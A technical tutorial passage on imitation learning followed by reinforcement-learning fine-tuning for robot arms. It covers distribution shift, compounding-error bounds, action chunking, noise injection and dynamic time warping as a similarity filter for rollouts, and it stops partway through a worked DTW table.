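# Keeping a learning agent near demonstrated behaviour: distribution shift from expert data and similarity-based filtering of online rollouts

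## What does it mean to learn from demonstrations and then from experience?

In imitation learning, a system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts the task itself and changes its behaviour according to a numerical score. Roboticists often use the two in sequence. Imitation produces workable behaviour quickly and without risky experiments, but the system tends to inherit the expert's limits, so reinforcement learning follows. During this practice, the system can reach situations that the recordings do not contain, and it can lose the behaviour it copied. One remedy is to compare each attempt with the recordings and stop or discard those that look too different.

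### States, actions and the places a policy goes

For example, a robot arm might have to push a block across a table to a marked target. Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov (2026) simulated nearly this task with two commercial arms in *Rainbow-DemoRL*. The *state* describes the situation at one moment. In their simulation, it consists of the arm's readings of its own configuration and the distances between its gripper and the relevant objects. An *action* is what the arm does next, here a set of joint velocities. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state; $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in state $s$. A real robot often has only a partial observation, such as a camera image, instead of the full state. Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that the same methods still run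 on observations, though the missing information can reduce performance.

One attempt at the task produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A trajectory from the expert is a *demonstration*, and one from the learner's current policy is a *rollout*. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps in an attempt, so a robot arm that makes ten decisions a second for twenty seconds has a horizon of 200.

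The *reward* is a number the learner receives after each step. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (Koprulu, Li and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments include pushing a puck, uses a sparse reward, which is 1 when the learner reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. A dense reward would also reward progress, for instance whenever the pushed object gets closer to the target. The learner tries to maximise the sum of rewards over a whole attempt, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, success after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 and success after 200 steps about 0.13, so the learner does better by reaching the goal sooner.

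How likely is a given trajectory? The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes its probability as a product:

$$\Pr(\text{trajectory}) = \mu(s_0)\times \pi_\theta(a_0 \mid s_0)\, f(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\times \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s_1)\, f(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\times\cdots$$

Here $\mu$ describes where the block starts, $f$ describes the physics of arm, block and table, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with network weights $\theta$. Each further step of the attempt adds one factor for the policy and one for the physics. Training changes only $\theta$, but each action affects the next state, so changing $\theta$ also changes which states come up later.

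Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave a notation for this dependence that much of the later literature uses. They write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when the learner has followed policy $\pi$ until then, and $d_\pi$ for the average of these distributions over the $T$ steps. We can estimate $d_\pi$ by counting. Suppose the expert records 100 pushes of 200 steps each, and the block is never in the left third of the table in any of those 20,000 steps. If the learner makes 100 pushes of the same length and the block is there in 3,000 steps, then the estimate of $d_\pi$ puts 15% of its weight on a region with no expert data.

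### Copying the expert

Demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick or similar device while a computer logs each state and action. The expert can also be a machine. Bhatt and colleagues took 5,000 to 10,000 trajectories per task from an agent that had trained for more than a million steps, and kept only attempts that earned at least 90% of that agent's best return.

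*Behaviour cloning* turns such recordings into an ordinary prediction problem. It cuts the trajectories into separate pairs of state and expert action, so that 50 demonstrations of 200 steps yield 10,000 examples, and then adjusts the network until its output in each recorded state matches the expert's action. For continuous actions such as joint velocities, a common measure of error is the squared distance between the two:

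$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert a_j - \pi_\theta(s_j)\rVert^2$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs. A policy that outputs probabilities is trained instead to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. Either way this is supervised learning, the same procedure that teaches a network to label photographs, and no reward enters anywhere.

The usual guarantees of supervised learning, though, require training and test examples to be drawn independently from the same distribution. A photo classifier satisfies this well enough, because a wrong label on one picture has no influence on the next picture. The arm's errors, however, change the states it reaches next. If it touches the block a few millimetres off centre, the block turns slightly. The expert always pushed through the centre, so the demonstrations may include no turned blocks. The policy must then extrapolate,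 and a poor action turns the block further.

In the notation of Ross and colleagues, with $\ell$ for the error in one state and $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy, behaviour cloning solves the problem on the left, while the arm's success depends on the one on the right:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\,\ell(s,\pi) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\,\ell(s,\pi)$$

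Ross and colleagues explain why it is hard to minimise the right-hand quantity from the start. Nobody can compute $d_\pi$ when the physics is complicated and unknown, so the only way to sample from it is to run the policy. And because $\pi$ appears in both the error and the distribution, the optimisation problem is not convex, even if the supervised version is. Another obstacle is that the recordings do not contain the expert's action for a turned block.

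So a low error on held-out demonstrations is weak evidence that the arm will get the block to the target. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point and recommends that engineers check data coverage, training choices and shift at deployment before they blame a failed imitation on supervised learning itself. The initial slip can happen even when the network is well fitted. Santana lists noisy sensors, delayed motor commands, physics that varies from run to run, and human demonstrators who hesitate or overshoot. The next section explains precisely how fast the resulting errors grow with the horizon.

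### Improving by trial and error

The arm starts from recordings because random motion on a physical arm is unsafe and because practice from nothing goes badly when the reward is sparse. Koprulu and colleagues note that stumbling on a rewarded sequence of actions becomes exponentially harder as the horizon grows. If a push consists of five stages and random motion gets through each with probability one in ten, one attempt in 100,000 earns a reward, and the rest carry no information about which motions were better. Even with dense rewards, learning from scratch can fail. Bhatt and colleagues left one combination of arm and block-stacking task out of their study because their baseline, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had failed to learn it within a million steps.

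Once a policy succeeds now and then, *online* reinforcement learning, meaning learning from attempts made during training, has something to build on. The version that matters most for what follows runs in a loop:

1. The current policy makes a rollout.
2. The computer stores each step of it, as state, action, reward and next state, in a *replay buffer*, a pool of past experience.
3. It draws random steps from the buffer and uses them to update the *critic*, a second network that estimates the discounted future reward that follows from an action in a state.
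4. It adjusts the policy towards actions to which the critic gives high values.

The critic is needed because scoring an action by the sum of the rewards that follow it is very noisy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the critic as a learned estimate that replaces this sum with something steadier. The update moves the critic's estimate for an action, $Q(s,a)$, towards a target $r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action the policy would take next. Suppose the critic's estimate for a nudge to the block is 0.60. The nudge earns no reward, but it leads to a state where the estimate for the policy's next action is 0.70. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 0.693, so the estimate for the nudge rises from 0.60 towards 0.693.

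When value targets are built from other estimates, both information about a distant success and errors can spread back to earlier steps in the attempt. If an action's value is overestimated, the policy shifts towards that action, and no evidence contradicts the estimate until the arm tries it. Bhatt and colleagues note that this overestimation is worse when learning uses recordings alone, since the learner cannot test the actions it rates highly.

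A replay buffer can include transitions from other policies, including the expert's, because a critic of this kind can learn from them as long as their rewards were recorded or can be computed. This allows a two-stage recipe in which the learner first clones the expert and then trains on its own experience, often with the demonstrations in the buffer from the start. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, call pretraining followed by fine-tuning the dominant recipe for learning policies that perform well. The policy at the end of the cloning stage is the *prior policy*.

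It is less clear which way of using demonstrations helps most. Bhatt and colleagues compared three: mixing them into the buffer, starting from pretrained networks, and letting a pretrained policy suggest actions during practice. When each was tested alone, the agent learned fastest with mixing, where half of each training batch came from demonstrations and half from practice. Among the methods that started from pretrained networks, a plain cloned policy with an untrained critic performed close to the best. These experiments used dense rewards and plentiful demonstrations from a strong machine expert, so I would not rely on the exact ranking for an arm with 50 human recordings.

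Dong and colleagues reached a compatible result. On six simulated manipulation tasks, they gave the same cloned policy either a critic pretrained on the expert data or a critic with random weights. The pretrained critic brought little or no lasting benefit and slowed learning on several tasks. Their explanation is that a critic trained on the demonstrations estimates how well the cloned policy will do if it stays unchanged, whereas practice requires the values of a better policy. The gap remained even when they started from a policy with a success rate near 100%. Rollouts therefore supply information that the demonstrations could not.

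### Two kinds of shift

"Distribution shift" has several meanings in this literature. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found definitions based on trajectories, on visited states, and on the difference between offline and online datasets. They would reserve the term for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction, such as the sensors or the physics, and they do not automatically count differences that arise through ordinary policy optimisation. Imitation learning usually uses the term more widely, for the difference between the states in the expert data and the states the learner visits. This difference can arise even when the table, the block and the arm stay the same. Two processes produce it, and they need separate names.

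*Execution drift* happens when a copied policy runs with fixed weights. Park and Lee (2026) explain in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* that cloning minimises error under the distribution of the expert's observations, but the robot is then judged under the distribution its own execution produces. The drift builds up within a single attempt, as the block turns a little and then a little more, and it would occur even in a robot that never practised.

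*Training drift* happens when the policy itself changes. Over thousands of updates, it moves away from the prior policy because the critic assigns higher values to other actions. This drift can improve the policy, as when the expert pushed the block along a cautious curve and the arm learns to push it in a straight line. It can also make the policy worse, as when the critic overrates a hard shove that sends the block off the table.

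Running the policy with frozen weights and comparing the states it visits with the demonstrated ones reveals execution drift, plus any contribution from training drift. Feeding the policy the expert's recorded states and measuring how far its actions have moved since cloning isolates training drift. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) applies a test of the second kind, tracking the policy's error on expert-stage data held out from training. In its setting, the learner no longer has the original data during practice, and the cloning loss stays on but is applied to the learner's own rollouts. The policy overfitted to its early, mediocre attempts, its error on the held-out data rose, its actions became less varied, and the critic then deteriorated too. Switching off the cloning loss prevented the initial collapse. Imitating poor rollouts can therefore cause training drift even without an overambitious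 pursuit of reward.

The standard measure of how far a policy's actions have moved is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities for each outcome and averages it under the first distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Using the numbers from a worked example in Santana, suppose the expert pushes straight, left or right with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.085 from the expert, one with 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.184, and a perfect copy has a divergence of zero. The divergence depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared, so swapping the expert and the first policy changes 0.085 to 0.092.

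Behaviour cloning fits this form, since the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as minimising the KL divergence from expert to learner, averaged over the expert's states. A small divergence does not rule out execution drift, because the average does not include the turned block. It also does not guarantee similar results. For fine-tuned language models, *TMS* (2026) proves that the expected score on other tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot change by more than the average of $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, with the divergence measured from the fine-tuned model to the original. A divergence of 0.085 therefore allows a change of up to 0.41.

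A similarity filter on training rollouts acts directly on training drift. If the arm starts flicking the block instead of pushing it as the expert did, a filter that discards the attempt keeps it out of the replay buffer, and one that stops the attempt early lets in only its opening steps. Later updates then have little or no flicking to reinforce. The filter affects execution drift only indirectly. Stopping a rollout ends the drift in that rollout, but a finished policy that runs without the filter must rely on its weights alone to bring a turned block back on course, and those weights reflect the rollouts that the filter let through.

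## Why do copied policies drift, and how fast do their errors grow?

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action in one of every hundred states that the expert visits. Over a 100-step task, it might lose about one step of good performance if it returns to familiar states after each mistake, or 37 if it never recovers from the first.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Their analysis uses costs instead of rewards. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ acts for $T$ steps. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the cloned policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The bound is

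$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The proof is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would do, so it visits the same states at the same cost. The error rates $\epsilon_t$ at each step $t$ average to $\epsilon$, so they sum to $T\epsilon$ over $T$ steps. The chance that the learner has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$, and therefore at most $T\epsilon$. Training doesn't limit what the learner does after a mistake, so we assume the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Each of the $T$ steps then adds at most $T\epsilon$ to the expected cost, for a total of at most $T^2\epsilon$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it can affect.

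Take $\epsilon = 0.01$ at every step, an expert whose cost is zero, and a cost of 1 for each step spent lost, including the step of the mistake itself. If the learner never recovers, the chance that it is lost at step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, and the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) = T - 99\left(1 - 0.99^T\right)$$

If each mistake costs only a single step, the expected cost is just $0.01\,T$.

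| Horizon $T$ | Lost until the end | One step per mistake | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.97 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 114.3 | 2 | 400 |

Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 multiplies the cost without recovery by 3.7, close to the factor of 4 that quadratic growth would give. Doubling it from 100 to 200 multiplies the cost by only about 3.1, because most attempts have already gone wrong by then and a failed attempt adds at most 1 per step. This limit also makes the bound useless once $T$ exceeds $1/\epsilon$, when the bound is higher than the maximum possible cost.

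For short tasks the bound still looks about twice as high as it should be, because it must also hold for learners that make their mistakes early. If all the error in a ten-step task falls in the first step, the learner has a 10% chance of going wrong for all ten steps, and its expected cost is exactly 1. Ross and colleagues also describe an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each output in a sequence from the previous one, so a second error can cancel the first. Even so, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ their formula gives 0.52 expected mistakes in 10 steps and 28.7 in 100.

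Mistakes add less cost when the expert could recover from them quickly. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the total extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. If an expert needs five steps to straighten a turned block, $u$ is about 5, and an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps adds at most 5 to the cost. But $\epsilon$ in this second bound is the error rate in the states the learner visits, which behaviour cloning does not control. DAgger, an algorithm from the same paper, addresses this by collecting the expert's choice of action in those states.

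### How the horizon can drop out

The quadratic bound holds $\epsilon$ fixed while $T$ grows. In practice an engineer has a fixed number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so $\epsilon$ may fall as $T$ rises. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses the problem with the number of demonstrations fixed and finds conditions under which the horizon has no effect on the loss.

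A simplified case shows the mechanism. Suppose the expert's policy is one of $N$ candidate policies, none of which acts randomly, and the learner picks any candidate that agrees with every action in $n$ demonstrations. Consider a candidate that would disagree with the expert somewhere along a demonstration with probability $p$. It survives all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. With $N$ candidates, then, the learner can be confident at level $1-\delta$ that its choice satisfies

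$$p \le \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, the probability $p$ that the learner makes any mistake during an attempt is at most 0.018, whether the attempt has 10 steps or 1,000. A mistake can lose at most $R$, the largest total reward an attempt can earn, so the expected loss is at most $0.018\,R$. If the only reward is 1 for success, $R$ is 1 and this bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, $T$. If every step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$.

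The older analysis gave a linear rate for sparse rewards and a quadratic one for dense rewards. It added up errors step by step, so fifty mistakes in the same demonstration counted as fifty failures, even though only the first matters for whether the attempt stays on course. Foster and colleagues extend the argument well beyond a finite list of candidate policies by using the logarithmic loss, which trains the policy to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible.

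The result requires fairly demanding conditions. The network must be able to represent the expert's policy, and the dependence on the horizon disappears completely only if the total reward has a limit that does not grow with the horizon. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step. Fitting a separate policy to each step gives $N^T$ candidates instead of $N$, so $\ln N$ becomes $T\ln N$ and the dependence on the horizon returns. In the paper's experiments on a simulated walking robot (Walker2d) and an Atari game, longer horizons did not noticeably worsen the copy when the number of demonstrations stayed the same.

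Errors also grow more slowly when the learner knows exactly how actions change the state. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that, for tasks with a finite set of states, the loss then grows as $T^{3/2}$ instead of $T^2$, a tenfold reduction at 100 steps. With three or more states, no algorithm can improve on the 3/2 exponent in the worst case. The result does not apply to an arm pushing a block of unknown weight over a surface of unknown friction, because the learner doesn't know exactly how its actions will move the block.

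All these results count an action as either right or wrong. That suits chess moves and the tokens of language-model agents, but it suits a robot arm much less well. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how language-model agents drift over many turns.

### Continuous actions

If the expert moves a joint at 0.50 radians per second, a cloned policy might output 0.497, which is very close but counts as an error if actions must match exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes this precise with a one-dimensional example. A learner can estimate a function whose slope never exceeds 1 to within an average error of about $1/n$ from $n$ noiseless samples, yet in the worst case its output differs from the true value with probability 1. With an error rate of 1, the quadratic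 bound becomes $T^2$, which is uninformative. Rounding actions into bins makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding introduces small errors.

For the arm, it therefore matters how small errors spread. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they can grow exponentially, even in systems that seem to tolerate errors well.

Their main theorem concerns systems without randomness, in which the next state is a smooth function of the current state $x$ and action $u$, and in which disturbances die out quickly. The last property has a precise form. Start the system from two states $x_1$ and $x'_1$ and apply two different sequences of actions. For some constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$, the distance between the two resulting states must satisfy

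$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert \le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the effect of a nudge shrinks to about 35% of its earlier size after ten further steps. This property must hold both when the system runs without a policy (*open-loop* stability) and when the expert controls it (*closed-loop* stability). The expert is smooth and deterministic, and its actions depend only on the current state.

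The theorem covers any learning algorithm, including offline reinforcement learning with full knowledge of the costs, as long as the learner uses only the demonstrations and does not know the physics. The resulting policy's action must depend only on the current state, its average action must vary smoothly with that state, and any random noise must have the same distribution in every state. An ordinary smooth network trained with squared error meets these conditions, with or without added fixed Gaussian noise.

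There is then a family of such problems on which supervised learning achieves an error of order $\epsilon_n$ on the expert's states, where $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. Yet for every learner of the kind just described, at least one problem in the family leads to an extra cost of at least

$$C_2\,\min\left\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

Here $C_2$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the policy's average action can change. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 1.6 at 10 steps, 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200 steps, but the expression stops growing when it reaches the ceiling on the right.

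This can happen even in a system that settles on its own. The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. In the part of the task that matters, the state has two coordinates, and the expert's demonstrations show movement only along the second. The learner therefore sees how the expert reacts to the second coordinate but not to the first. Copying the expert's action cancels an interaction between the coordinates that was helping to keep the first one stable.

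After that, a deviation in the first coordinate evolves independently. With one setting of the construction, each step multiplies the deviation by $1.4 + a$ in one system and by $-0.9 + a$ in the other, where $a$ is the learner's own reaction. The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier is between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $a$ to be between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$ in the first system and between $-0.1$ and $1.9$ in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of $a$ works for both systems. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, lets the deviation grow by 15% a step in either system, so a deviation of one millimetre exceeds one metre after 50 steps. Each expert could shrink the deviation because it can match its reaction to the system it is in.

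Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the full construction. As they trained a network by ordinary cloning, its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling while its performance in rollouts got worse. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system is stable when actions don't depend on its state. The benchmark is contrived, and doing nothing would fail at a task such as pushing a block, but it shows unusually clearly that held-out error can be a misleading measure of rollout performance.

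Policies outside the theorem's restrictions can sometimes avoid this error growth. Consider a one-dimensional system that multiplies a deviation $x$ by either $\rho$ or $-\rho$ at each step, then adds the learner's action. Here $\rho$ is now above 1 and the sign is unknown. A policy that alternates between $-\rho x$ and $+\rho x$ brings the deviation to zero within two steps, because one of the two actions cancels it whichever sign is correct. In the simulations, a diffusion policy, which generates an action by repeatedly removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary cloning.

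No such trick works in general if the physics is unstable without the expert's control. In a second theorem, the extra cost is at least a constant times $\min\{2^T\epsilon_n, 1\}$ for every algorithm and every kind of policy, including those with memory. This requires about 48 state dimensions at a horizon of 200, but the bound doesn't need a long horizon to become large. Because the first term doubles with each step, an initial error of one in a million reaches the ceiling of 1 in 20 steps.

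These theorems are consistent with the earlier ones, because the logarithmic-loss result requires a learner that reproduces the expert's exact actions with high probability, which is generally impossible when the expert is smooth and non-random and the actions are continuous. The exponential results concern worst cases. They show that no method of the restricted kind is safe on every stable system, but not how many real tasks behave this way. Foster and colleagues saw no exponential growth in error on Walker2d, which has continuous actions.

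Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if the learned policy satisfies the stability condition above when run on the true physics, the extra cost is at most $\frac{C}{1-\rho}(2+L)$ times the total error on the expert's states. With $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 1$, the multiplier is 30 at any horizon. But demonstrations alone may not reveal whether the learned policy is stable.

### Committing to several actions, and demonstrating with noise

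In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) worked out when each of two practices already used in robot learning helps with this problem.

In *action chunking*, the policy observes the state once, predicts several actions, and carries them out before observing it again. This can limit error growth in the two-system example, where the damage came from the learner's reactions to its own deviation, because the learner reacts less often. Suppose each reaction can triple a deviation, while the system alone shrinks it by 20% a step. A policy that reacts at every step multiplies the deviation by $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$ per step, while one that reacts every eighth step multiplies it by $3 \times 0.8^8$, or about 0.5, per eight-step chunk.

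The theorem requires that the system be open-loop stable and that the policy be stable under whatever model of the physics its predictions imply, even if that model is wrong. If the chunks are long enough, the execution error is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants, so chunks can be fairly short. Chunk length here means the number of actions the robot executes before observing again, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a policy that predicts eight actions and executes one.

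Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated tool-hanging task with full state information. They trained policies with different prediction lengths on 100 expert trajectories and varied how many of the predicted actions each policy executed. Executing slightly more actions sharply raised the success rate, while prediction length had a smaller, temporary effect. In this task, a fast low-level controller tracks target positions for the arm's gripper, which provides the open-loop stability. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking made its performance much worse. A block-pushing arm that takes joint velocities, like the one in the earlier example, may be somewhere in between.

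The unstable case calls for different data. In *noise injection*, the expert chooses an action, the robot executes it with a random disturbance added, and the computer records the action the expert intended. The disturbance pushes the robot slightly off course, so the next recorded action shows how to come back. Zhang and colleagues recommend a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations. If the noise has scale $\sigma$ and half the demonstrations are clean, they prove that the execution error is at most of order

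$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times(\text{error on the mixed demonstrations})$$

where both errors are squared. The horizon enters linearly instead of exponentially, and halving the noise makes the guarantee four times weaker. The theorem needs smooth physics, a smooth expert and learner, an expert whose control is stable, and noise below a limit that depends on the smoothness. Contact between a gripper and a block starts and stops abruptly, so a pushing task meets the smoothness condition only in part.

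Plain random noise is enough, even though it does not visit every direction in the state space evenly, because it enters through the same motors as the policy's mistakes. The physics therefore amplifies noise and mistakes most in the same directions, so the data are densest where the learner needs them. The clean half of the data matters because noise pushes trajectories off the expert's normal path, and a policy trained only on noisy trajectories can be slightly wrong about that path however much data it has.

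In the HalfCheetah experiments, the largest noise setting moved each of six motor commands by about 0.4 on a scale from $-1$ to 1. Policies trained on the intended actions improved, while those trained on the disturbed actions failed badly. With enough noise, a single round of data collection performed about as well as DAgger and another method that returns to the expert repeatedly. At a moderate noise setting, the proportion of clean trajectories made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. I find these experiments the more convincing half of the work for robotics because they test the recovery explanation fairly directly, changing only the coverage and the labels while keeping the expert and physics the same. Noise this large could still be unacceptable on a real arm handling fragile objects.

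A third approach changes the training loss rather than the data. In *Stable-BC*, Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024) model the rate of change of the difference $z$ between the current state and a demonstrated one as $\dot z = Az$, where the matrix $A$ depends on the physics and the policy. If all eigenvalues of $A$ have negative real parts, small differences shrink. The method penalises eigenvalues with non-negative real parts, so the policy learns to return towards the demonstrations.

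When the robot has no model of how its surroundings will move, the method also penalises the sensitivity of the robot's motion to those surroundings, such as how strongly the paddle responds to the puck in Mehta and colleagues' air hockey task. Too strong a penalty would keep the paddle near its demonstrated positions and make it miss the puck. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between stability and performance and keep the ordinary cloning loss to counter it. They report better results than existing methods in simulation and with a real arm, but any rule that rewards closeness to the demonstrations for its own sake still faces this conflict.

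### What this implies for a filter

In the worked example, the cost rose from 1 to 37 because the learner had no data on how to get back to the demonstrated behaviour. Distance from the demonstrations does no harm in itself, so a turned block matters little if the demonstrations include turned blocks.

A filter can limit how many steps the policy spends lost during training. If it ends every rollout after the fifth lost step, the expected number of lost steps in a 100-step attempt falls from 37 to about 3. The policy still has its 1% error rate, though, so the expected number returns to 37 if it later runs without the filter.

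The two-system example suggests that a strict filter could be harmful. The learner there did not know which system it was in, and a single step off the demonstrated path would have been enough to find out. With $a = -0.25$, a small deviation grows by 15% on the same side in one system and flips to the other side in the other. The exponential theorems apply to learners that never observe this, and Simchowitz and colleagues leave open the value of online practice. A filter that discards every rollout with a visible deviation removes this observation and returns the learner to the setting of the theorems.

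So the threshold has to allow deviations that are large enough to learn from but small enough to recover from. The time available to intervene depends on the physics. If deviations grow by 15% a step, going from one millimetre to ten centimetres takes 33 steps, or about three seconds for an arm that makes ten decisions a second. If they double each step, it takes seven steps. In the second case, a filter that examines only finished rollouts can still keep bad data out of the buffer, but it cannot stop the arm in time.

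Noise-injected demonstrations would widen the range of deviations the policy can recover from, since they contain the expert's corrections for moderate deviations. The filter should then compare rollouts against these demonstrations too, or it will reject rollouts in states where the policy has learned how to act. The hardest rollouts to judge are those that stray beyond all the demonstrations and still return, because they contain recoveries that the expert never showed.

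## How is the similarity between a rollout and a demonstration measured?

The simplest measure compares each step of the rollout with the same-numbered step of the demonstration and adds up the differences. It fails when two good attempts differ in speed. Suppose the expert pushes the block 30 centimetres along a straight line, and we record only the block's position on that line, in units of 10 centimetres. The demonstration is 0, 1, 2, 3. A rollout that hesitates for one step and then makes the same push is 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. Over the first four steps, the differences are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which total 3. A second rollout, 0, 1, 1, 1, 3, stalls a third of the way along and then knocks the block the remaining distance in one step. Its differences are 0, 0, 1 and 2, which also total 3, so it gets the same score as the delayed push even though it skipped part of the path.

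Dynamic time warping (DTW) handles differences in speed by letting one step of either sequence match several steps of the other. The method comes from speech recognition, where two people say the same word at different and uneven speeds. *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition* (Sakoe and Chiba, 1978) set out the rules that robotics papers still use.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Instincts*, show the effect on two robot trajectories that follow similar paths at different paces. On a scale where 1 means identical, step-by-step comparison gives a similarity of 0.69 and DTW gives 0.95. Yeh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Constrained Imitation Learning*, provide better evidence than this single example, because they tested both measures in an experiment. Their learner had weaker motors than the expert, so a planner generated new demonstrations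 that the weaker robot could perform, choosing actions that kept its states close to the expert's. A policy then cloned these demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, with motor commands limited to 90% of their normal range, the average return was 1,054 when the planner compared states step by step and 2,845 when it used DTW. The gain was smaller on HalfCheetah with commands limited to half their range, from 2,158 to 2,669. A weaker robot often needs extra steps to cover the same path, so flexible timing should help most in this setting.

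### The cost table

Let the rollout be $a_1,\dots,a_M$ and the demonstration $b_1,\dots,b_N$. The *local distance* $c(i,j)=\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert$ is the mismatch between rollout step $i$ and demonstration step $j$. An alignment is a list of matched pairs $(i,j)$ that obeys three rules:

- **Endpoints:** it starts with the pair $(1,1)$ and ends with $(M,N)$.
- **Order:** neither index ever decreases.
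- **No skipping:** from one pair to the next, at least one index increases, and neither increases by more than 1.

The DTW distance is the lowest total local distance of any such alignment. The stalling rollout never visits position 2, so without the last rule, an alignment could skip that step of the demonstration and the rollout's distance would be 0.

Even these short sequences of five and four steps allow 129 alignments, and the number rises steeply with length. Dynamic programming avoids checking them one by one. It fills in a table in which $D(i,j)$ is the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ steps of the rollout with the first $j$ steps of the demonstration. The last pair in that alignment is $(i,j)$, and the pair before it can only be one of three neighbours, so

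$$D(i,j)=c(i,j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The table starts from $D(1,1)=c(1,1)$, and entries outside it count as infinite. The DTW distance is the bottom-right entry, $D(M,N)$. For the rollout that hesitates, the table is:

| Rollout | Demo 0 | Demo 1 | Demo 2 | Demo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | **0** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
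| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | **0** |

The bold entries trace the best alignment. Both zeros in the rollout match the demonstration's single zero, so the pause costs nothing and the distance is 0. The stalling rollout gives a different table:

| Rollout | Demo 0 | Demo 1 | Demo 2 | Demo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | **0** | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | **1** | 3 |
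| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | **1** |

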